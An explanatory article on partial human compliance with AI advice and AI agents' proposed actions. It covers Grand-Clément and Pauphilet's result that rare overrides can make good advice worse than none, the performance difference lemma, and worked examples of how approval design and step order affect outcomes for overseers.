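# Partial human compliance with AI recommendations in the oversight of AI agents

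## What it means to follow an AI agent's proposals only in part

Partial compliance means carrying out some of the actions that an automated system recommends and overriding the rest. Operations researchers call it partial adherence and have studied it among doctors, shop managers and warehouse workers. It now also occurs with AI *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, sending messages or editing files. The software around an agent usually lets a person refuse some of these actions, and the agent then has to continue from the resulting state.

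In an invented case, the manager of a small furniture shop keeps her customer list in an old spreadsheet, and a supplier has just postponed a delivery. She asks an agent to move the list into a database and warn the customers whose orders will be late. The agent proposes ten actions, and the software pauses for her approval before each. She approves the first five, which back up the spreadsheet, create the database, transfer the records, count them and pick out the late orders. The sixth would delete 40 records that look like duplicates. She refuses it because she recognises that two of the records are for different people with the same name. She approves the seventh, which looks up an address for each late order, and the eighth, which drafts the warning. The ninth would send the warning with a copy to the supplier. She removes the supplier from the recipients and approves the message. She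 also approves the tenth, which archives the spreadsheet.

The manager is the *overseer*, the person who can approve, refuse, edit or interrupt an agent's actions. She is also the agent's user, which is common. Agents ask their users for approval as they work, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this blurs the line between the two roles. An *override* is any decision that leads to something other than the proposed action, so her refusal and her edit both count, as would an interruption or a takeover of the task. Her *compliance rate*, written θ, is the share of proposed actions that went ahead as proposed, which was eight out of ten, or 0.8. The *fallback* is whatever happens in place of an overridden action. For the sixth action it was nothing, and for the ninth it was her own version of the email. The *status quo* is the result she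 would have got with no agent, by spending an afternoon telephoning customers from the order book.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation. The agent had one and the manager had another, but the events in the shop followed a *combined policy*, a mixture of the agent's proposals and the fallback. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, express the mixture for algorithmic advice in one line:

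combined policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

The baseline is the decision maker's existing practice. At θ = 1 the person follows every recommendation, and at θ = 0 they follow none. The formula treats every recommendation as equally likely to be followed, which is a simplification, since the shop manager who objected to a deletion would probably not have objected to a backup.

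### Right and wrong refusals

A proposed action may be right or wrong, and the overseer may approve or refuse it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer approves | The task moves forward | The error takes effect (over-reliance) |
| Overseer refuses | The task loses a good step (under-reliance) | The overseer catches the error |

The names in brackets come from research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Some of this research asks people for their own answer before showing them the algorithm's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, sorts outcomes by whether that first answer was correct and whether the person then abandoned it. An overseer seldom has a first answer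 to compare. The shop manager, for example, had no opinion about duplicate records until she saw the command to delete them.

An action is "right" here if letting it go ahead leads to a better final result than the fallback would, and "wrong" if it leads to a worse one. An action can therefore contain a mistake and still be right. For example, a clumsy warning to customers is better than no warning. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. Our definition follows Canale and Soulis (2026), who make a similar comparison in *ReplayRCA* for agents in mid-task, with other AI models as the supervisors. They restore the environment to the moment before a step, replace the agent's action with the supervisor's, and let the agent continue from there several times. They then subtract the agent's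 success rate with its original action from its success rate with the replacement. An intervention in a run that was going to succeed anyway can therefore score below zero.

Refusing a proposal is not a fault in itself, because refusal is part of an overseer's job. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, a person who oversees a high-risk system can disregard, override or reverse its output, and can stop the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which sets no target for the number of approvals. If four in ten of an agent's proposals are wrong, an overseer who makes no mistakes has a compliance rate of 0.6, and a higher rate would mean that some wrong proposals had been approved.

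A little arithmetic shows how much the rate conceals. Let *w* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong proposals that the overseer refuses, and *f* the share of right proposals that she refuses. Then

θ = 1 − [*w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *f*]

Suppose two overseers each review 100 proposals, ten of them wrong. One refuses exactly those ten, while the other refuses ten good proposals and approves all the wrong ones. Both have a compliance rate of 0.9. To distinguish such overseers, researchers use the hit rate (*h*) and false-alarm rate (*f*) from signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick signals out of noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, uses the two rates to separate sensitivity (how well the overseer distinguishes wrong proposals from right ones) from the decision criterion (how readily it refuses anything). The study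 also records whether the overseer refused for the right reason, since a generally suspicious overseer will catch some errors by accident.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. It leads people to refuse right actions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, which leads people to approve wrong actions. Because the first lowers the compliance rate and the second raises it, an overseer who is prone to each at different times may have an unremarkable rate.

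### Advising and acting

Much of what researchers know about partial compliance comes from decision support, where an algorithm advises and a person acts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that such studies usually use the judge-advisor framework, which researchers first used to study advice between people. In this framework, an advisor offers an opinion and a judge decides what to do with it. If the judge does nothing, the advice has no effect, as when a doctor ignores a suggested prescription.

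An AI agent takes actions itself. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for deciding how much autonomy an organisation should allow its agents, places advising and acting on neighbouring levels. At the lower level, the agent gives advice and does not act on its environment, so its errors can do harm only through a person's decision. At the higher level, it carries out multi-step tasks itself under human supervision.

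Here inaction has the opposite effect. An agent under supervision continues until somebody stops it, so an overseer who looks away in effect approves its actions. Approval checkpoints, like the pauses in the shop, reduce this effect. Anthropic, an AI company, tells developers who use its agent software that a permission request can stay open indefinitely, with the agent halted until someone answers. But once agents carry out long and complex chains of actions, humans cannot approve each one, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It recommends human decisions at defined points that depend on the action's risk and reversibility, alongside monitoring and batch review. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the range of roles users can have. At one end, an operator directs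 the work and calls on the agent for help. Further along, an approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent for something consequential, and an observer has only an emergency off-switch.

A compliance rate also depends on which actions the agent asks about. Suppose an agent sets out to take 200 actions and asks about ten of them, and the overseer refuses two. Her compliance rate is 80 per cent if only the requests are counted and 99 per cent if all 200 actions are. The size of the proposal matters too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of requests to run single actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents.

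Some control does not show up in either figure. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched their agents in real time. They relied more on setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing its output afterwards. For example, a developer who has put deletion on a list of forbidden commands may never have to refuse a proposal to delete something.

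### What happens instead

A person who overrides advice generally does what she would have done without it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet therefore need only one baseline policy. In a hospital, the baseline is the current standard of care, which is both the doctor's fallback after rejecting a recommendation and what the hospital would have had without the algorithm.

With an agent they come apart, because an override can have three different sequels.

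The person may take over the task herself, or she may edit the proposal and have her version run through the agent's tools. Not every design permits a takeover. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a user who collaborates with an agent can take control at any time, while one whom the agent merely consults may be able only to pause it and ask for changes. A person who does take over inherits a half-finished job in a state that the agent created. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to make a very small change, such as a different font size, but first spent quite some time working out code that they had not written.

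Alternatively, the rejected part of a proposal may be left undone, with nothing in its place. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, lets developers offer four responses to a paused action. The overseer can approve it, edit it, reject it, or answer in place of the tool. A rejected action does not run, and the agent receives a message about the rejection. This is what the overseer wants when a command is dangerous, but if later steps depend on the rejected action, its result will still be missing.

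The third possibility is that the agent makes a new proposal. Anthropic's software passes the reason for a refusal back to the agent, which may then adjust its approach. The overseer can also suggest an alternative or replace the instructions altogether. The new proposal may be better than the old one or the same idea in another form, so the overseer has to judge it afresh. Edits can have a similar effect. LangChain advises developers to keep them modest because a large change to an action can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times or do something unexpected.

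For agents, then, the formula needs a fallback policy in place of the baseline. The status quo is no longer part of the mixture and serves only as the standard of comparison.

### Worse than the overseer alone

In the furniture shop example, the agent's seventh action looked up addresses by taking the first record under each customer's name. That would have worked on a list without duplicates, but the manager had refused the deletion and the agent carried on with its plan. The first record was often the older one, so a dozen warnings went to addresses that no longer existed. Either of them would have reached more customers alone. The agent would have deleted two genuine customers but reached everyone else, and the manager would have reached everyone by telephone, though slowly. Her refusal was a mistake by the definition above, although her reason for it was sound. To see the danger, she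 would have had to know how the next step worked.

A person can spoil the work of a good agent, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows for this where the material is too complex for the user to follow. The outcome in the shop is worse, because the manager and the agent together also did worse than the manager could have done alone. The data-protection bulletin TechDispatch (2025) lists the common belief that such combinations work better as a wrong assumption. Gaube and colleagues treat joint performance above that of either party as the most demanding standard that oversight can meet. For algorithmic advice, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet have proved that even rare overrides can push results below the status quo. Their theorem concerns a person who reverts to her own established practice, but an overseer of agents often does something else. Whether a good agent and a competent overseer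 can together do worse than the overseer alone, and under what conditions, is therefore still an open question.

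## How occasional overrides can make good advice worse than none

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet first released their theorem on rare overrides in 2022, and *Management Science* published it in January 2026. It concerns a person who receives repeated advice during one task, such as a doctor who treats the same patient for several months. She follows some recommendations and otherwise does what she has always done. Designers usually compute such recommendations assuming that she will follow every one. Each recommendation is then one step of a plan, and a good first step can be a bad choice if she later abandons the plan.

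### The model

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the task as a *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions. In each period, the task is in one of a fixed number of *states*, such as a patient's state of health. The decision maker chooses an *action*, such as a dose, and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the period was. The task then moves to its next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions do not affect these probabilities.

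A *discount factor* λ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward once for every period of delay, so a reward of 1 is worth λ after one period and λ² after two. The *return* of a policy, written R, is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet interpret λ more concretely in one of their proofs, as the probability that the task continues for another period. A task then lasts two periods on average when λ is 0.5, and 100 periods when λ is 0.99.

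The combined policy is the mixture introduced earlier, in which the doctor follows the recommendation with probability θ in each period and otherwise follows her own policy. Each choice is independent of the earlier ones, and the model does not include her reasons. She may distrust algorithms, or she may know something about the patient that is missing from the data, but both look like chance to the algorithm's designer.

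A mixture of two policies need not have a return between theirs, because the doctor in the model chooses afresh in every period and can begin a task with one policy and finish it with the other. If she picked one policy at the start of each task and kept to it, her results over many patients would be a weighted average of the two policies' returns.

### Five states and four routes

A task with only five states can show the danger. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that State 2 could represent a new treatment that the doctor is not used to prescribing. The other medical labels in this table are illustrative.

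| State | Reward per period | Doctor's own next step | Recommended next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: patient arrives | 0 | State 3 | State 2 |
| 2: new drug | 0.1 | State 5 | State 4 |
| 3: usual drug | 0 | State 4 | State 5 |
| 4: recovery | 1 | stays there | stays there |
| 5: failed treatment | 0 | stays there | stays there |

Both policies lead to recovery, the doctor's own through State 3 and the recommended one through State 2, where it collects an extra 0.1. Recovery begins in the third period and is permanent, so the value of the doctor's status quo policy is λ² + λ³ + λ⁴ + … = λ²/(1 − λ). Full compliance adds 0.1λ to this value, and no other policy does better.

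Each policy also contains a mistake, which is harmless as long as the doctor sticks to that policy. She would manage the new drug badly, but under her own policy she never prescribes it. The AI's recommendation for State 3 is also bad, but a doctor who follows every recommendation never reaches that state. If she mixes the policies, either mistake can affect the outcome. Her two decisions give four possible routes. The last two columns show each route's probability if she follows nine recommendations in ten, and its return when λ is 0.5.

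| Route | How it comes about | Probability | At θ = 0.9 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 4 | She follows the advice twice | θ² | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 1 → 2 → 5 | She follows it, then overrides it | θ(1 − θ) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1 → 3 → 5 | She overrides it, then follows it | θ(1 − θ) | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 → 3 → 4 | She overrides it twice | (1 − θ)² | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Weighting each return by its probability gives an expected return of 0.455. The doctor would have got 0.55 by following all of the algorithm's advice and 0.50 without the algorithm, so following 90 per cent of the advice made her results worse than following none of it.

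The general formula comes from the same table. With probability 2θ(1 − θ) the doctor switches policies halfway and loses the whole value of recovery. With probability θ she passes through State 2 and collects the small bonus. Therefore

R = λ²/(1 − λ) + 0.1λθ − 2θ(1 − θ) · λ²/(1 − λ)

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet rearrange this as

R = status quo + 2θ · λ²/(1 − λ) · (θ − θ̃), where θ̃ = 1 − 0.1(1 − λ)/(2λ)

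The break-even compliance rate is θ̃. Between zero and θ̃, the bracket is negative and the doctor would do better without the advice. For λ = 0.5, the break-even rate is 0.95. The return is lowest at half that rate, θ = 0.475, where it is about 0.27. A doctor who starts by following none of the algorithm's recommendations and gradually comes to trust it therefore gets steadily worse results until she follows almost half of them. Her results then improve, but she has to follow more than 95 per cent before they are better than when she started.

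Longer tasks are less forgiving:

| λ | Status quo | Full compliance | Break-even rate | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 95% | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 8.10 | 8.19 | 99.4% | 4.09 |
| 0.99 | 98.01 | 98.11 | 99.95% | 49.05 |

The value of recovery grows with the length of the task, but the bonus for passing through State 2 stays below 0.1. For λ = 0.99, a doctor who follows 99 per cent of the recommendations loses about 1.8 compared with her status quo, while full compliance would gain her only about 0.1. To do better than her status quo, she would have to override fewer than one recommendation in about 2,000.

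Part of the harm comes from the algorithm's wrong advice for State 3. Suppose the designers correct it to recommend moving to State 4. Harm then arises only when the doctor starts the new drug on advice and then manages it in her own way. For λ = 0.5, the break-even rate falls from 95 to 90 per cent. For λ = 0.99, the correction halves the loss from switching policies for a doctor with 99 per cent compliance, from 1.8 to about 0.9, but she is still worse off than she was without advice.

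### What one deviation costs

The loss is so large because the doctor cannot undo her second decision. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, studied the same kind of mixture in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Such programs often take a random action at a fixed rate to discover something better. In their example, a program has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The best path for a program that never takes a random step runs along the edge, but one that does take random steps gets better results by keeping some distance from it.

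For each state, Shani and colleagues calculate the cost of deviating once and then acting perfectly ever after. If L is the largest of these costs, then the return falls short of the best possible one by at most

(1 − θ) · L/(1 − λ)

The proof covers a policy that already allows for the deviations, and it assumes that the program's estimates contain no error. A short argument extends the result to advice that makes no such allowance. In each period the person deviates with probability 1 − θ, a deviation causes a loss of at most L, and the discounted weights of all the periods sum to 1/(1 − λ), so the expected total loss is at most (1 − θ)L/(1 − λ). If people can repair every deviation with little loss, partial compliance does little harm.

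In the five-state task, the harm from an override depends heavily on the state. For λ = 0.99, an override in State 1 lowers the return by only 0.1 if the doctor acts perfectly afterwards, because the usual drug also leads to recovery. An override in State 2 lowers it by 99. Her compliance rate does not distinguish between the two.

Another test of a recommendation is whether it would help if the doctor followed it once and then returned to her own policy. If every recommendation passes this test in every state, she cannot do worse than her status quo at any compliance rate. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, a standard result about Markov decision processes. The new drug fails the test. For λ = 0.5, prescribing it once and then returning to her own policy gives a return of 0.05, compared with 0.50 for not prescribing it.

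Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, used the same quantity to choose moves in chess. Chess engines rate a move assuming that strong moves will follow it, but a weaker player may not find them. The researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from games on the website Lichess to predict the next move and the likely result of the game for a player of a given rating. They compared two assistants, each of which could step in for a limited number of moves. One chose the move that the engine Stockfish rated highest, while the other chose the move after which a player of that rating, continuing alone, would be likely to score best.

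In simulated games with few interventions, moves suited to the player did better than Stockfish's at every skill level. Narayanan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 20 people and 600 games. Moves suited to the player significantly improved the results of weak and intermediate players, and worked about as well as Stockfish's for strong players. The experiment is good evidence that the strongest move is not always the best one to suggest. It is weaker evidence that good advice can be worse than none, because Stockfish's suggestions may have been less helpful than the suited moves but still better than no help.

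### How large the loss can be

The general result is Proposition 4.1 in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. For any compliance rate strictly between 0 and 1, and any number M, however large, there is a decision problem in which a person ends up at least M below her status quo if she follows, at that rate, the advice that would be best for someone who follows all of it.

The proof uses the five-state task. As λ approaches 1, recovery becomes more valuable and the break-even rate also approaches 1. The break-even rate eventually exceeds any chosen compliance rate, and from then on the loss grows without limit.

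This argument starts with a compliance rate and then looks for a problem that suits it, whereas someone with a particular task starts with the problem. The return of a given task changes continuously with θ, so if full compliance beats the status quo, overrides that are rare enough cannot push the return below it. How rare they have to be depends on the task, and in the five-state example with λ = 0.99 it was one in 2,000. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove something stronger, that every problem has a threshold below 1 above which the advice that is best under full compliance remains the best advice to give.

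In the proof, the loss is "arbitrarily large" only in absolute terms, because the status quo grows along with M. As λ approaches 1, the loss approaches a fixed share of the status quo, 2θ(1 − θ). This share is half for a doctor who follows one in two recommendations and just under 2 per cent for one who follows 99 in 100.

Rare overrides can do much greater relative damage if the bad state is disastrous rather than merely disappointing. Suppose State 5 represented a lasting injury, with a reward of −99 in every period instead of 0. For λ = 0.99, the doctor who follows 99 per cent of the recommendations would then have a return of about −96, compared with 98 if she never used the algorithm.

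Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe these results as worst-case statements, and prove them by constructing a problem for each compliance rate. Such a proof shows that these problems exist, but not how common they are or how large the loss is in a typical one. Proposition 4.1 is therefore not enough for a hospital to conclude that its doctors should stop overriding an algorithm. The hospital would also need to know which unfamiliar situations the advice leads to and what its doctors do in them.

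### When a mixture beats both policies

The same task produces the opposite result when Grand-Clément and Pauphilet change only the reward in State 5, from 0 to 2 per period. State 5 is now twice as good as State 4, so in State 2 the doctor is right to follow her habit instead of the recommendation. She never benefited from this habit on her own, because she never went to State 2. The recommendation for State 3 is now right as well, although nobody who followed all the advice would ever get there.

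For λ = 0.5, the doctor's own policy still returns 0.50 and the recommended policy 0.55, but the mixture returns 0.635 at 90 per cent compliance. Its return peaks at about 0.78 when compliance is slightly over 50 per cent. The mixture beats both policies at every compliance rate strictly between 5 and 100 per cent.

Switching policies halfway is as likely as before, but it now leads to a better outcome. This improvement is still due to chance. Someone who knew the task well would always go from State 2 to State 5 and obtain 1.05, more than any mixture of the two policies can achieve.

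A mixture of the two policies can outperform both only if neither is optimal. If the advice is optimal for the task, as in the original version of the example, no pattern of overrides can improve on full compliance. This condition is hard to meet in practice, because an algorithm is optimal only for the problem its designers specified. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that people and algorithms may each have only part of the relevant information, or may pursue different objectives, and that richer models could show other ways for them to complement each other. The basic model leaves out the doctor's ability to judge recommendations, so she is as likely to override a good one as a bad one.

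### Decisions that do not affect each other

Everything so far depends on actions that change what happens next. Suppose instead that patients arrive independently and each needs a single decision, so what the doctor prescribes for one patient doesn't affect the condition of the next. The best recommendation is then the one with the highest immediate reward, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that it is the same at every compliance rate.

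Overrides still reduce the return in this setting. The combined return is a weighted average of the returns from the doctor's own decisions and the recommended ones. If her own decisions are worth 60 and the recommended ones 80, following half of the recommendations is worth 70. As long as the advice is better than her own practice, each additional bit of compliance helps, and she cannot do worse than she would without the advice. A radiologist who reads a series of unrelated scans is roughly in this position, but one who also decides which scan the same patient should have next is not.

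Partial compliance can also be harmless at some points in a longer task. If the person's own policy already achieves the best possible return from a given state onwards, the algorithm can recommend what she would do there anyway.

### Simulations of machine repair and medical treatment

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated two less artificial tasks from the research literature, both with λ = 0.99. They compared two kinds of advice. *Full-compliance advice* is best for a person who follows all of it. *Compliance-aware advice* gives the highest return for a person who follows only a share θ of it. Compliance-aware advice can never leave her below her status quo, because the algorithm can recommend what she already does. In the original five-state example with λ = 0.5, recommending what the doctor already does is the best advice if her compliance rate is below 90 per cent.

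The machine in the repair task passes through eight conditions, the last being a breakdown. It earns 20 per period while it works, 18 during a normal repair, 10 during a long one, and nothing when broken. Advice that assumes full compliance is to wait in the four best conditions and repair in the others.

The treatment task has five levels of illness and a state for death. A low dose earns 20 per period, a medium dose 15 and a high dose 10, because stronger treatment is more invasive, but higher doses make recovery more likely. The full-compliance advice is a low dose at the two mildest levels and a high dose at the other three.

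The researchers repeated each simulation with different assumptions about the person's own policy:

| Task | Person's own policy | Largest shortfall of full-compliance advice | Where the shortfall is small or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repairs | 13.34% | None for θ of 0.88 or more |
| Machine | Waits until it breaks, then repairs | 4.01% | About 0.5% at most for θ of 0.35 or more |
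| Treatment | Always a low dose | 6.52% | None for θ of 0.82 or more |
| Treatment | Always a medium dose | 0.97% | None for θ of 0.51 or more |
| Treatment | Always a high dose | Close to 0% | None for θ of 0.20 or more |

These percentages measure how far full-compliance advice falls short of the best compliance-aware advice, not how it compares with the status quo. An owner whose status quo is never to repair her machine has a return of only about 170, calculated from the rewards and probabilities that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet publish, while the returns in that simulation rise towards 2,000. A result 13 per cent below the best available is still well above 170 at all but the very lowest compliance rates. The owner could have had better advice, presumably including earlier warnings to repair, but the shortfall doesn't mean that she should have ignored the advice she got.

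For the treatment task, the same calculation gives about 706 for a doctor who always prescribes a low dose and about 1,640 if she complies fully. No recommendation lowers her result if she follows it just once. For example, a high dose helps a seriously ill patient even if the doctor returns to low doses in the next period. Partial compliance therefore cannot take her below 706. Doctors who always prescribe medium or high doses start from about 1,138 and 991, and they also gain from full-compliance advice at every compliance rate.

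The comparison is closer for the owner who repairs her machine once it has broken. Returns in that simulation range from roughly 1,700 to 1,900, so a 4 per cent shortfall is a large part of what the advice could add. Even so, the simulations are much better evidence for adjusting advice to the people who receive it than for withholding it. They also assume that people override at random, and nobody tested the advice on real doctors or machine owners.

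The treatment results depend heavily on what the doctor does when she overrides the algorithm. If she usually prescribes high doses, she already does what the algorithm recommends for the three more serious levels of illness, so her overrides matter only for patients with mild illness, who get stronger treatment than they need for a period. If she usually prescribes low doses, her overrides affect the sickest patients. At the most serious level, one override raises the risk of death in that period from 10 to 30 per cent.

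## Which agent tasks are harmed when only some steps are approved

Whether a recommendation can harm a patient depends on its effect when the doctor then returns to usual practice. The same test works for an agent's actions, with the overseer's fallback in place of the doctor's usual practice. Suppose an overseer approves one proposed action and overrides all later ones. The *step value* of that action is her result minus the result of overriding that action too. Backing up a spreadsheet has a step value of about zero, because a backup does no damage if the work stops there. Taking a website offline for repairs has a negative step value, because the site stays offline if nobody approves the repairs.

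### Adding up the step values

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved what is now called the performance difference lemma. The lemma expresses the difference between any two policies' returns as a sum over single steps, and gives the exact gain or loss from partial compliance.

Let V(s) be the expected return from state s onwards if the fallback happens in every period. In period t the task is in state sₜ, produces a reward rₜ and moves to state sₜ₊₁. The quantity

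rₜ + λV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

compares what this period led to with what the fallback would have led to on average. Now multiply each period's quantity by λᵗ and add them all up. The V terms cancel in pairs, because period t contributes +λᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) and the next period contributes −λᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁). What remains is the discounted sum of the rewards minus V(s₀), which is the gain over having the fallback from start to finish.

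In a period with an override, the quantity is zero on average, because V already assumes the fallback. In a period when the proposal goes ahead, its average is the step value, written A(sₜ). Proposals go ahead with probability θ, so

gain = expected sum over all periods of λᵗ × θ × A(sₜ)

where the states sₜ are those that the combined policy actually reaches.

If no proposal in these states has a negative step value, the gain cannot be negative at any compliance rate θ. This also holds when the overseer approves some kinds of action more readily than others, because θ then varies from term to term but is never negative.

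A negative step value makes harm possible but not certain, because a later step may make up for it. That compensation requires approval of both steps, so it is proportional to θ², while the loss is proportional to θ. The loss therefore outweighs the compensation when compliance is low. In the five-state example with λ = 0.5, the move to the new drug has a step value of 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45. The next recommendation has a step value of +1 in State 2, which the doctor reaches with probability θ, and −1 in State 3, which she reaches with probability 1 − θ. Both values are halved because they come one period later. The total is −0.45θ + 0.5θ² − 0.5θ(1 − θ) = θ(θ − 0.95), which gives the same break-even rate of 95 per cent as before.

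Kakade and Langford designed a learning algorithm to mix policies safely. In each round, it replaces a small share of its old policy with a new one, but only if the new actions have a positive step value on average in the states that the old policy visits. If the share is small enough, the mixture improves on the old policy. This guarantee does not cover a plan that an agent made assuming every step would go ahead.

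The formula compares the combined policy with the fallback alone, which is the status quo for the doctor but not always for the overseer. If refused actions are left undone, the fallback alone means the job never gets done. An overseer who would otherwise have done the job herself can then be worse off using the agent, even if every step value is positive.

### Switching a database before copying its records

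The order of two steps can determine whether partial compliance does any harm. In a hypothetical example, an agent is moving an online shop to a new database that still lacks some customer records. The agent proposes to switch the shop's application to the new database and then copy the missing records. Completing both steps is worth +1. The switch alone is worth −20 because customers cannot find their orders. Doing neither is worth 0, and so is copying records into a database that nobody uses. The overseer approves each step independently with probability θ, and a refused step stays undone. The task is short, so discounting is unnecessary.

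The switch has a step value of −20. Once it has happened, the copy has a step value of 21, because it raises the result from −20 to +1. The expected value is therefore

θ × (−20) + θ × θ × 21 = θ(21θ − 20)

The expected value is negative for any compliance rate below 20/21, or about 0.952. An overseer who approves nine steps in ten gets an expected value of −0.99 from a plan that would have worked if she had approved every step. The expected value is lowest, at −4.76, when the compliance rate is about 0.48.

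The worse the half-finished state is, the more compliant the overseer has to be. If the loss from leaving the job half-finished is L times the gain from finishing it, the break-even compliance rate is L/(L + 1). That is 50 per cent when the loss and the gain are equal, 83 per cent when the loss is five times as large, and 99 per cent when it is a hundred times as large.

If the agent copies the records first and then switches the application, the copy has a step value of 0 and the switch adds 1, so the expected value is θ², which is never negative. This holds only if the agent drops the switch when the overseer refuses the copy. If the agent proposes the switch anyway, the shop can still end up with missing records, and the expected value is again θ(21θ − 20).

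The agent can also ask for a single approval and then carry out both steps or neither. The whole plan has a step value of +1, so the expected value is θ.

| Design | Expected value | θ = 0.61 | θ = 0.90 | θ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, then copy | θ(21θ − 20) | −4.39 | −0.99 | 0.36 |
| Copy, then switch | θ² | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| One approval for both | θ | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

At the approval rates that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, 61 per cent for plans and 97 per cent for single actions, approving the whole plan is worth 0.61 here and approving single steps in the original order is worth 0.36. Whole-plan approval therefore gives the better result, even though the overseer refuses far more often. Approving single steps in the safer order is worth 0.94, more than either. Single-step approval would also beat whole-plan approval in the original order if the loss from the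 half-finished state were less than about 11. The 61 per cent figure covers all plans, good and bad, so the rate for a good plan like this one is probably higher.

Approving each action separately harms longer plans more. An overseer who approves a random 97 per cent of actions will approve every step of a 17-step plan just under 60 per cent of the time.

An agent needs a higher compliance rate to be worth using if the developer could have moved the database by hand. Suppose doing it herself, more slowly, would have been worth 0.5. The agent that switches first would then need a compliance rate of about 97.7 per cent to do better than she would alone. The agent that copies first would need about 71 per cent, even though none of its steps has a negative step value.

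### When a refused step stays undone

When a person refuses an agent's action and puts nothing in its place, any harm comes from what the agent has already done and what it does next. A doctor who overrides an algorithm's recommendation, by contrast, prescribes something else, which may clash with a treatment the algorithm has begun.

The result is then the value of the state in which the work stops. If every possible stopping state is at least as good as the starting state, partial compliance cannot leave the overseer worse off. A developer can test a plan this way without knowing the compliance rate, by checking whether the system could remain permanently in each of those states.

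The number of possible outcomes depends on what the agent does after a refusal. If it stops at the first refusal, a ten-step plan can end in 11 ways, one for each number of completed steps from zero to ten. If it skips refused steps and continues, the same plan can end in 1,024 ways, one for each combination of completed and missing steps. The furniture shop's agent continued after the manager refused the deletion step, which produced a combination that neither of them had considered.

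Some half-finished states also get worse with time. An online shop that cannot find its customers' orders, for example, loses more orders every hour. In such cases, leaving a permission request unanswered overnight can do as much damage as refusing it.

Interrupting an agent does not always leave the task unfinished. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 user interruptions in Claude Code by cause. In 7 per cent, users had received enough help to continue on their own, and in another 7 per cent they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. These users could continue without the agent, and may have stopped it exactly where they wanted.

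### Why replanning is not enough

An agent can detect that a step is missing and change its plan. The algorithm in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model can react in a similar way because it has a recommendation for every state, including those the doctor reaches by overriding it. Partial compliance can still do harm because the algorithm recommends the new drug as if the doctor would also follow its next recommendation.

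In the database example, suppose the overseer refuses the copy after the switch has been made, and the agent proposes the copy again in another form. If her decisions are independent and she is equally likely to approve each time, one more attempt lowers the break-even rate from 95 to 78 per cent, and two more lower it to 64 per cent. But an overseer who had a reason to refuse the copy will probably refuse it again, in which case further attempts achieve nothing.

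The new plan may also cause harm if she approves only some of its steps, as the old one did. If she refused the copy because it would slow down the live shop, for example, the agent could propose to take the shop offline, copy the records and bring the shop back online. If she approves the shutdown but refuses the copy again, the shop will be offline as well as missing records.

To avoid this, the agent has to allow for refusals before it takes the first step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculate such advice by replacing the original task with a modified one, in which each recommended action has its normal effect with probability θ and the baseline policy's effect with probability 1 − θ. Any standard method for Markov decision processes can then find the best recommendations. They also prove that if designers adjust the advice in this way, the best achievable return never falls as compliance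 rises.

In the database example, the modified task gives the agent a reason to copy first. An agent that expects approval for every step has no reason to prefer either order, because both are worth +1. With an expected compliance rate of 97 per cent, copying first is worth 0.94 and switching first is worth 0.36. If the agent had to switch first and expected compliance below 95 per cent, it would do better not to start.

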